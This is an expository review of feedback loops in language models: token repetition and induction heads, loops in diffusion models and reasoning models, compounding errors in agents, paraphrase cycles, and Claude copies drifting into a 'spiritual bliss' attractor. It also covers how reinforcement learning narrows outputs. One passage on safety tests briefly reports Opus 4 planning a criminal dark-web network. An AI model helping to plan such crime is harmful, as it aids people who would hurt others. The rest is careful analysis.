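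The researchers then gave the model each looping passage twice in a row, without the text that had led up to it. The model went on repeating the passage every time. This gave them pairs of loops with identical words, one that arose naturally and one they induced.

The model gave the repeated tokens high probabilities from the start in the natural loops, but in the induced loops the probabilities began much lower and jumped once the context contained two copies. Part of this difference comes from the design, because the natural passages consisted of the model's own top choices in that context, while the induced ones began without any context that made them likely.

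Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how strongly each attention head favoured the next token of the loop over its most likely competitor. Two heads supported both kinds of loop, but in natural loops they became fully active only after two cycles. A third supported natural loops but worked against induced ones, and a fourth was active only in induced loops. Nearly all heads supported natural loops at least slightly. In induced loops, most heads had very little effect, and a few worked against the repetition more strongly with each cycle.

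One plausible reading is that the surrounding text starts a natural loop through the contributions of many heads, and copying heads also contribute once there are two copies to match. But the researchers only estimated each head's contribution. They didn't switch any heads off, so they couldn't tell which ones are necessary for a loop.

When the context already held several copies of a passage, nucleus sampling seldom stopped either kind of loop. The induced loops mostly kept the same words even at high values of p, while the natural ones often switched to repeating something else. A remedy that breaks up one repeated passage may therefore just lead the model to repeat another.

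### What happens without induction heads

If induction heads drive these loops, removing them should stop the repetition. The strongest claim for their role comes from *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which argues that induction heads come to dominate the model's output scores during repetition and shut out the other heads. Its first author, Shuxun Wang, withdrew the paper in December 2025, so it should not count as evidence. The claim also fits poorly with the natural loops in Pythia, where nearly every head contributed.

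Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and tested whether it could still recognise patterns. After ten examples, the model had to tell sequences like XHXH from sequences like ZEWF. Switching off one of its 1,024 heads, the one that scored highest as an induction head, made little difference. Switching off three or more reduced the share of patterned letter sequences the model recognised by about 75 percentage points, and some of its output broke down.

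This makes any drop in repetition after removing induction heads hard to interpret. The model may loop less because it has lost the circuit that sustains loops, or because it can no longer copy or write properly. Repetition neurons allowed finer control. Doan and colleagues found that switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetitive output and only slightly reduced pattern recognition. Switching off those in the last layers also reduced repetition, but it lowered pattern recognition by up to 60 points.

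An informal set of experiments on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, had the opposite result. Removing its six strongest induction heads made the model repeat nearby words more often, while removing six other heads had almost no effect. The increase was largest with three to five heads removed and then shrank, and GPT-2 medium behaved similarly. Perhaps induction heads also help a model use more distant parts of the context, and without them it repeats words from the most recent text. The experiments counted repeated words within short stretches of text, so the result may not apply to whole-sentence loops, but it is still a good reason to doubt that removing induction heads would reliably stop repetition.

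### A feedback loop inside a diffusion model

In the models discussed so far, the loop runs through tokens the model has already written. Diffusion language models have another loop, which acts before they choose any tokens. These models write a whole passage at once, starting from random numbers, refining them over many steps and converting them into words at the end. At each step the model computes a draft of the finished passage, and in many such models this draft becomes part of the input to the next step. Specialists call this self-conditioning, though other researchers use the term for a different effect in chatbots.

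Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied this feedback in a family of models called ELF, which they ran without prompts (*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). In texts from one version, ELF-B, 7.3 per cent of four-word sequences had appeared earlier in the same text. Ninety per cent of the texts were more repetitive than almost any BBC news article in the comparison set.

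The feedback was clearly a cause of the repetition, since weakening it reduced repetition and turning it off cut the rate to 0.1 per cent. The feedback was also useful, because the model's grammar score fell from 80 to 52 without it. Using more refinement steps, which means more passes through the feedback loop, increased repetition from 2.2 per cent at 32 steps to 15.3 per cent at 128.

The team measured the loop's gain by changing the draft slightly and recording how much the next draft changed. A draft is a long list of numbers, so it can change in many directions, and each can have a different gain. Even the highest gain stayed below one, so the loop settles. But one direction gradually came to dominate. Two-fifths of the way through the process, the two highest gains were equal. By four-fifths of the way through, the highest gain was three times the second highest, and repetition in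 the drafts had risen from 3.2 to 11.6 per cent.

As in the weak two-answer loop, a gain below one still multiplies a steady push by 1/(1 − gain). In the team's simplified model, that push comes from the rest of the refinement process. For illustration, a gain of 0.9 makes the push ten times as large, while a gain of 0.3 makes it only about 1.4 times as large. A direction with a higher gain can therefore outweigh the others without any runaway growth.

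Zhang and colleagues then tried to reduce the repetition. They generated 4,096 texts and calculated the difference in average feedback between the most and least repetitive quarters. At every step, they subtracted a fixed amount in the direction of that difference. This lowered ELF-B's repetition from 7.3 to 4.5 per cent and left its grammar score almost unchanged. Subtracting a random direction didn't help, and neither did subtracting one calculated from shuffled repetition scores. The method also reduced repetition in two other diffusion models, LangFlow and Plaid.

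The direction the team subtracted only partly matched the one with the highest gain. Their similarity was around 0.5, where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.04. Subtracting the highest-gain direction itself reduced repetition less consistently. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that feedback causes repetition, but weaker evidence that a single dominant direction explains it. ELF-B's text was also poor, with GPT-4o, which the team used as a judge, rating its fluency at about 1 out of 5.

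A common automatic quality score had partly hidden the problem. Texts score better on it when GPT-2 Large can predict them more easily. ELF's texts scored better the more repetitive they were, presumably because GPT-2 is also subject to the self-reinforcement effect and gives high probabilities to repeated phrases.

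## Reasoning loops and mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and they can repeat the same steps even when no sentence repeats. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) describes a small model counting the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several more times.

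*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines a reasoning loop as a repeated return to a step the model has already found to be wrong. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 83 per cent of its failed attempts under greedy decoding and 48 per cent with nucleus sampling. For a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, the figures were 52 and 38 per cent.

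### Loops of digits and loops of statements

LoopBench, the test set from *Circular Reasoning*, contains 700 problems meant to provoke loops, 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division, and roots found by Newton's method of successive approximation. The other four are Tower of Hanoi puzzles, puzzles about who is lying, logical paradoxes, and problems that require finding a path through a grid. The instructions forbid skipping steps, which can make solutions very long. One problem is to list the moves that transfer 20 disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, though a correct description of the pattern also counts.

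A numerical loop is a repeating run of digits more than 500 tokens long, while a statement loop repeats a sentence or group of sentences. The table shows the percentage of problems on which four open models produced each kind of loop. The runs at higher temperatures also allowed a wider choice of tokens, so temperature may not explain the whole difference between columns.

| Model | Kind of loop | Temperature 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
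|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Digits | 31 | 17 | 15 |
| | Statements | 61 | 45 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Digits | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| | Statements | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Digits | 20 | 28 | 39 |
| | Statements | 33 | 13 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | Digits | 50 | 18 | 18 |
| | Statements | 1 | 0 | 2 |

At a temperature of 0.6, the first model looped on 62 per cent of the problems, the highest rate at that setting. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training it on reasoning generated by a larger model, R1. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5 per cent with reasoning switched on, nearly always in digits. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced the Claude and Gemini models.

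The rates for digits may be too high. The researchers write that they chose the 500-token limit because no problem needs more than 500 digits, but one of their printed examples asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a correct reply ends in 700 zeros and would count as a loop in any model that treats each digit as a token.

### How a statement loop develops

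The researchers studied the stages of a loop mainly in Qwen3-8B and a distilled model with 14 billion weights. A statement loop tends to begin at an impasse, when the model can't find a solution but keeps writing. It produces sentences such as "maybe I need to approach this differently", and uses words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" more often. These words appear at points of high entropy, where the text could continue in many ways. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal replies, they were most common just before the repetition began, which is also when the model's attention to earlier words of this kind peaked.

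Next, the model starts repeating the same ideas. To detect this, the team averaged the model's activations over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups with similar averages. In the examples they show, the model began to cycle through the same few groups while still wording each sentence differently.

The model then repeats itself exactly, and entropy drops abruptly to almost zero. The activations for a repeated word become nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Attention normally concentrates on the beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repetition, they receive even more attention.

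The team measured the order of these events but inferred that each one causes the next. They didn't remove the "Wait" words or alter the model's attention to see whether the loop still formed. An impasse could produce both the hesitant words and the loop, and the repetition could cause the extra attention to recent text. Numerical loops also start differently, typically when a calculation produces a long run of repeating digits.

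In one experiment, researchers inserted a short instruction to conclude and give the answer once a sentence had repeated three times. The 7-billion-weight distilled model then finished its reasoning within about 4,000 tokens in 80 per cent of cases. Loops that the paper calls nearly inescapable are therefore often easy to interrupt from outside, although the answer may still be wrong.

The early-warning method looks for the change in activations before the wording repeats. A simple classifier gives each sentence a score, x, for how closely its activations resemble those in known loops. The program keeps a running total,

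Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score in normal reasoning. One odd sentence raises S only briefly, but a series of them keeps pushing it up. The alarm sounds when S stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

Across eight models, this method caught 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops before they began, typically about 40 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 per cent of normal replies. The test sets contained about as many loops as normal replies, so a larger share of its alarms were correct than would be if loops were rarer. If only 5 per cent of replies looped, about six in seven alarms would be false, even with the version that caught 74 per cent of loops and raised false alarms on 24 per cent of normal replies.

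### Why some models get stuck

Pipis and colleagues trace loops to what a model failed to learn in training. Under greedy decoding, the small distilled model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its answers to AIME problems, compared with 4 per cent for the larger model that had supplied its training examples. In one case, the team gave the larger model the smaller one's text up to the point where the loop began. The larger model continued without looping, so the text alone wasn't enough to cause the loop.

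Their explanation starts from a choice between a difficult step forward and an easy step back. Suppose the correct step comes next in 70 per cent of the training examples, and the other 30 per cent start again. A model that can't distinguish the correct step from four other possible steps can at best give each of the five a probability of 14 per cent. Starting again still has a probability of 30 per cent, so greedy decoding always chooses it.

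The team tested this by training a small transformer to find its way through simple graphs with five branches. Under greedy decoding it found the goal in only 5 per cent of cases, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. A second experiment removed the difficult choice and trained the model to pick branches evenly. Small preferences for certain branches remained and persisted across visits, so greedy decoding kept returning to the same ones. The self-reinforcement effect can then make either kind of loop harder to leave.

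*Circular Reasoning* reports no clear link between a model's size and how often it loops, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models loop more. The LoopBench results partly support both. At a temperature of 0.6, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models looped less as their size rose from 7 to 32 billion weights, on 62, 56 and 50 per cent of problems. The three Qwen3 models all stayed close to 30 per cent.

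Newer open models still loop. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, tested Google's Gemma 4 models on requests for long lists, such as all 88 constellations. On prompts chosen because they tended to cause loops, 46 of 256 replies looped. Changing a small number of neurons or sub-networks reduced this to 12. But when the two larger models were allowed longer replies, they often fell into "doom looping" instead, rephrasing doubts about the same fact for thousands of tokens. One kept returning to the title of a television episode and wrote that it was looping. The researchers suspect that the models lacked the fact, which removing repetition can't fix.

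In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026), seven open models from 2025 wrote code with a limit of 32,000 tokens per run. Of the runs that reached the limit while still reasoning, 94 per cent contained a loop of repeated text, compared with 1 per cent of the runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens but still gave an answer. Of all the runs that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens, 22 per cent contained no loop, so long reasoning doesn't always mean that a model is stuck.

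### When earlier mistakes cause new ones

Mistakes in a model's earlier answers can also make it more likely to make new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. It is different from the feedback of the same name in diffusion models. They tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word and must add that word's value to a running total.

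Even a constant error rate would make long runs unreliable. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ, which falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This takes 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. In the experiment, accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes was below half.

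To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. For example, if the history wrongly gave the total as 60 and the next word was worth −10, the correct answer was 50.

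With an error-free history, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Larger models declined less, and the largest were almost perfect. But adding errors to the history reduced the accuracy of all the models that answered without reasoning first, including very large ones like DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is good evidence that the errors caused the decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce plausible continuations of text treats a history full of mistakes as a pattern to continue.

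Evidence from AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, is harder to interpret. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 58 per cent of mistakes in the first third of failed runs were new rather than consequences of earlier ones, compared with 39 per cent in the last third. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses with newer models such as GPT-5.4, the most common type of long-task error was a step that was correct in itself but used a wrong earlier result. Neither finding shows that agents became more likely to make new mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a difficult task may cause both the first error and the later ones.

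### A wrong count that persists

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated these effects in a bookkeeping task with up to 400 steps. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, had to number each record, add two integers and recognise records it had seen before. When its output was not altered, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's earlier numbers, at around step 100, to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it.

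Most of those later steps would be correct under the running-sum task's scoring rule, because the model was still adding one each time. The planted mistake persisted, but it did not make the model worse at counting.

A reminder of the true count before every message corrected all 20 runs within one or two steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each message, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. None went wrong with the reminder, while 19 of 20 had errors with neutral text of the same length instead. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable, and only four of the 15 runs that received one recovered and stayed correct to the end.

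The reminder came from the experimenter, who always knew the right number. In practice, a system would need another reliable source for that number, such as a separate program that keeps the count. The experiment also tested only one small model on a very simple count.

### Why thinking has opposite effects

Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Yet Qwen3-8B produces statement loops on LoopBench at a rate of 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the version without reasoning training.

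The feedback comes from different text in each case. In the running-sum task, it comes from the model's answers in previous turns. The thinking from those turns is no longer in the context, and the model didn't refer back to its old answers in its new thinking, so the old mistakes had little influence. A statement loop develops within a single stretch of thinking, where all the earlier doubts and failed attempts are still in the context. Thinking can let the model work independently of its earlier answers, but it also produces a long new text that can feed back on itself.

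Results from six models tested through online services fit this account. With thinking switched on, statement loops became more common in all six, while numerical loops became less common in five. But most of the differences were small. For example, statement loops in Claude Opus 4.1 rose from none to two in 700 problems.

It isn't clear which part of thinking prevents self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of plausible continuations, or removing old thinking from the context may be enough. Writing out the steps doesn't seem to be enough, because Gemma 3 models prompted to do so still made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. But their earlier working stayed in the context, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

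### What the remedies cost

Raising the temperature is easy and often reduces statement loops, but it doesn't correct what the model failed to learn, so answers can still be much longer than necessary. In the graph experiment by Pipis and colleagues, the model took 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, while one that had learned the task perfectly would have needed 25. A higher temperature can also introduce errors into precise work. It is unlikely to help much with self-conditioning, since the decline in the running-sum task looked similar at different temperatures. Penalising repeated tokens can also cause errors. At a strong setting, one Gemma 4 model began to produce made-up programming commands because the penalty made the correct ones it had already used less likely.

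A program can instead end the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and make the model answer. For one distilled Llama model, Twist and colleagues found that this reduced the tokens generated per correct answer from about 300,000 to 61,000. The best limit varied by model and task, and they chose it after seeing the results. Asking for brief reasoning is easier but less dependable. One such prompt reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that reached the token limit from 21 to 4 per cent, but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by at least 17 percentage points.

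Restarting discards the useful work along with the loop. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt should produce the same loop. With sampling, a model that looped 62 per cent of the time on every problem would need 2.6 attempts on average to avoid a loop. Problems that cause loops more often would take more attempts.

Asking the model to check itself uses extra tokens and creates new opportunities for error. In the running-sum task, Gemma 3 improved at first but then ran out of context sooner, while Qwen3's thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier finding that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse, but the studies it covers haven't settled whether such self-correction helps.

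Trimming the context removes old mistakes before they can influence new answers, and it saves tokens. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer. Trimming suits a running total because the next step needs only the latest value, but if that value is already wrong, the error remains. A task that depends on an instruction from fifty turns ago could also fail.

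Editing an agent's history is risky because the agent's mistakes can have effects outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a planning task, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a note explaining the mistake and giving the correct value, the new model got 66 per cent of the next few entries right, compared with 51 per cent after a note with no useful information. In another version, the researchers changed the history to show the correct value being entered, but left the wrong one in the plan. This reduced the score to 44 per cent, from 50 per cent with the original history. One possible reason is that the new model uses the history to decide what still needs doing, so it doesn't return to an entry that the history shows as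 correct.

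## What models converge on when they are fed their own replies

A program can also use a model's whole reply as the next prompt, either for the same model or for another one. The text can change from round to round without repeating a sentence, but it often converges on a predictable result.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then keep paraphrasing the results, for 15 rounds in total. Each prompt contained only the latest version, so the models couldn't copy from earlier ones. One sentence was about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round seven, GPT-4o mini called it "a safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating the minority. In round eight, the phrase became "a protection to stop" a majority from overpowering the minority. In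 round nine, the model returned to its wording from round seven, with one word added.

The team measured this alternation with a periodicity score,

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) · Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),  summed from i = 3 to M,

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and M is the number of rounds. The edit distance d counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled so that 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had simply stopped changing would score 1, so a high score isn't enough to establish a cycle. But when the team compared every version with every other, versions two rounds apart were more alike than neighbouring ones.

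The instruction to paraphrase helps explain the cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from the current text, so the previous version is a good answer: it has the same meaning in different words, and the model has already assigned it a high probability. Strong negative feedback produced a similar cycle of two states in the two-answer loop from the first section. Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for a paraphrase that differed from both that version and the current text. The cycle then had three versions instead of two, as this explanation predicts.

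Other tasks that a model can roughly undo gave similar results. On whole paragraphs, the score was 0.80 for paraphrasing, 0.86 for polishing and 0.87 for translating back and forth. Alternating between four different models didn't break the cycle, so the cycle can't depend on the quirks of a single one. Replacing 5 per cent of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

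The experiment's design probably strengthened the cycle, because in each round the program drew ten paraphrases and kept the most probable one. Picking one of the ten at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Picking the least probable one also weakened it, but the meaning drifted more.

### Loops through pictures

A loop can also pass through two kinds of model, one that draws a picture from a description and one that describes the picture. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) started such loops from text prompts and from photographs of people showing different emotions. From the second round onwards, the similarity between consecutive pictures was mostly above 0.75 out of a maximum of 1. The main exception was the loop that started from a text prompt about happiness.

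Small changes can add up to a slow drift even when neighbouring pictures are very similar. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a loop that began with the words "a happy day" and gradually moved from a wedding shoot to an ordinary walk in a garden, although every picture still fitted the original words. The generator has to invent details that the text leaves open, the caption records some of them, and the next picture has to include those. Loops that began with a picture stayed much closer to their starting point, presumably because a picture leaves less open. The evidence for this difference is a handful of illustrated cases, with no measured rate.

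### Two copies of Claude

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on its testing of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had two copies of Opus 4 talk to each other, giving them only an open-ended instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then moved on to effusive thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

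The company counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one, 54 times on average. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but it appeared in only a sixth of them, and one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses.

When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage. In automated safety tests, about 13 per cent of conversations reached that stage within 50 turns, even though another program had given Opus 4 a role or a job. In one, Opus 4 started by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with lines about a "gateless gate".

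### How the favourite topic changed

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. The most common topic for Opus 4.6 was how far the exchange was a performance (46 per cent), and for Mythos Preview it was uncertainty about its own experience (50 per cent).

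That last category is close to consciousness. A typical Mythos Preview conversation opens with a question about what the other copy's experience is like "right now", which a different scheme might have counted as consciousness. The fall from 72 to under 5 per cent therefore probably overstates how much the subject changed.

The endings changed more clearly. Opus 4.1 finished in capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji in 32 per cent of its conversations, but no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66 and 57 per cent of conversations respectively. In 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies remained coherent but kept discussing why they couldn't finish, agreeing that one message would be the last and then replying to it.

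These later results can't show what today's Claude models do. Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 (all 2026) have no section on such conversations.

### Debates between different models

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) examines 20-turn debates instead of free conversation. The 20 topics included the death penalty, school uniforms and Pokémon GO. One side argued for a proposition and the other argued against it. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself, and others paired different models.

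To compare the endings, the researchers turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that another network computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They subtracted the average for each topic, so that a debate about zoos wouldn't look different merely because it mentioned animals. For each model's debates with itself, they then calculated

S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A).

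W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's final replies from their centre. D(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final replies and those of B, the model whose final replies are closest to A's. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model's replies end up in a region of their own.

But the score can't fall below 1. D(A, B) equals W(A) plus the average squared distance of B's endings from A's centre, so dividing by W(A) gives 1 plus something that is never negative. Two models with identical sets of endings would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, including Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini Flash's endings were closer to Nemotron's centre than Nemotron's own endings typically were. The score doesn't establish that the regions are distinct, though they could be, since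 a compact group of endings can sit to one side of a scattered one.

Other checks give better support. Repeated runs of selected debates finished in similar places, and the models moved apart even when the researchers gave both sides a neutral role. A silhouette score measures whether points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.07 when the endings were grouped by model and −0.03 when grouped by topic. The models do differ, but the difference is small and their endings overlap a lot.

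An embedding also leaves out information, so two texts can have similar embeddings and disagree completely, as Grok's supporters and opponents did at the end of their debates. Conversely, two models that make the same argument in very different styles can have dissimilar embeddings. Because the analysis of end regions uses only the last reply, it can't distinguish a debate that has settled from one that is still changing.

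### Which model pulls the other

When two different models debated, their endings were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated itself. To find out which one had moved, Ko and Geiping calculated

α = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²,

where a is the model's ending when it debates itself on that topic, b is its partner's ending when the partner does the same, and m is the model's ending in their joint debate. A value of 0 means no movement towards the partner, and 1 means that the model has moved the whole way along the line between them.

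Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average of 0.27. It pulled four of its five partners clearly more than they pulled it, but the difference with Qwen 3.5 was too small to show which model pulled more. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, and the paper describes it as especially malleable. However, its only partner in the 17 reported pairings was GPT-4o mini, so it may be easily influenced by that model but not by others.

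A judge model scored Haiku at 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Haiku's debate partners also made more of these comments than they did when debating themselves. Debates in general became friendlier. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last few. Yet opinions did not consistently become more extreme. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions, whichever side they started on, while Grok remained strongly supportive.

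### Why the conversations drift

One explanation, which Ko and Geiping attribute to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that small biases compound. Each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, so a mild tendency to be appreciative grows into mutual adoration. In the terms of the first section, the gain is above one until the language can't become any more effusive. This explains the escalating thanks and emoji better than it explains why the conversations turn to consciousness, since Opus 4's often did so in their opening messages, before there was much to amplify.

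A second explanation is the character that developers train a model to play. The blogger nostalgebraist argues that this "assistant" is an incompletely written fictional character, and that the model fills the gaps based on its training. With no human in the conversation, it may fall back on the traits that training reinforced most. Ko and Geiping also cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations along which the models drift away from the assistant character during long conversations, especially self-reflective ones. Differences between Claude generations suggest that training matters, but the generations differ in too many ways to show that character training is the cause.

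The third explanation is that the copies have nothing left to do. Anthropic observed that some conversations began with a small invented project, such as writing a sonnet, but the project faded within a few turns and the models then tried to say goodbye or repeated themselves. This explains why the option to leave made such a difference to Opus 4, but not why one model's conversations end in Sanskrit and another's in an argument about how to stop, or why 13 per cent of the conversations with a task followed the same pattern.

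These explanations could all be partly right. An absence of tasks may give the loop room to develop, training may supply its subject, and compounding may make the language more extreme. Experiments could separate them by changing one part at a time:

- Replace one copy's replies with calm, prewritten messages. If the other copy still becomes ecstatic, mutual amplification isn't necessary.
- Run the same openings on versions of one model saved before and after its character training. If only the later version drifts towards spiritual language, that training is a likely cause.
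- Introduce a new task every few turns. If the drift disappears, the lack of a task was necessary for it, although something else could still determine where it leads.

### How far the word "attractor" applies

Anthropic's free conversations are a weak test of whether many starting points lead to the same ending, because nearly all began with similar instructions. The safety tests had more varied starting points, and most of those conversations did not reach the spiritual state within 50 turns.

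Ko and Geiping's debates are a better test because they started from 20 topics. If each model had a single end state, its debates on different topics should have become more alike. With the topic averages removed, the spread of replies shrank between the first and last turns for three models but grew for the other five. It more than doubled for Claude Opus 4.5, though cost limited that model's debates to ten turns. The researchers therefore describe the end states as broad regions rather than points.

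Another difficulty is that the context keeps growing, so even two copies that exchange the same emoji for ten turns read a longer text each time. The paraphrase loop is much closer to the mathematical meaning, because each round starts from only the latest text, and the cycle survived when the researchers altered that text. A comparable test for conversations would insert an unrelated message at turn 25, once the copies had settled into their usual ending, and measure how often they returned to that ending.

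## How training on scored outputs narrows a model

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, and the changed model produces the next batch of answers to be scored. A response can therefore grow stronger through use, as long as it also scores well. This was not the case in Drake's ChatGPT conversations, because a chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation, even when two copies talk to each other for thirty turns.

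The scores come from two main sources. In mathematics and programming, a program usually checks the final answer. For most other writing, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. Both kinds of score can narrow a model's output, for partly different reasons.

### When two correct answers compete

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two are correct and score 1, and the third is wrong and scores 0. The average score is 0.8. An answer's advantage, A, is its score minus this average, so A is +0.2 for each correct answer and −0.8 for the wrong one.

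The basic training rule, called the policy gradient, works on the logits, the raw numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. On average it changes each logit in proportion to p·A, because a more probable answer turns up in more of the samples. The changes here are +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16. The commoner correct answer gains on the rarer one, although both are equally correct. Repeating the calculation in small steps gives these probabilities:

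| Wrong answer | Commoner correct answer | Rarer correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The rarer correct answer gains slightly at first, then falls well below where it started, even though it never receives a bad score. The process also slows down, because a correct answer's advantage shrinks as the average score approaches 1. Going from the fourth row to the fifth takes about eight times as many steps as going from the first to the fourth.

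This competition depends on the update rule as well as the scores. A variant called the natural policy gradient changes the logits in proportion to A instead of p·A. The logits of both correct answers then rise equally, so their probabilities stay at a ratio of five to three. In a real network, answers also share weights, so raising one can raise or lower others.

### How quickly entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out how such updates change a model's entropy, H. For a small step of size η,

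ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log p, p·A).

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when answers that are already probable also tend to receive the largest increases. In the three-answer example with η = 1, the formula predicts a fall of 0.032 nats in the first step, and the exact fall is 0.035. If only the rarest answer were correct, all three changes would reverse and entropy would rise at first. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) makes the general point that rewarding improbable answers during training flattens the distribution.

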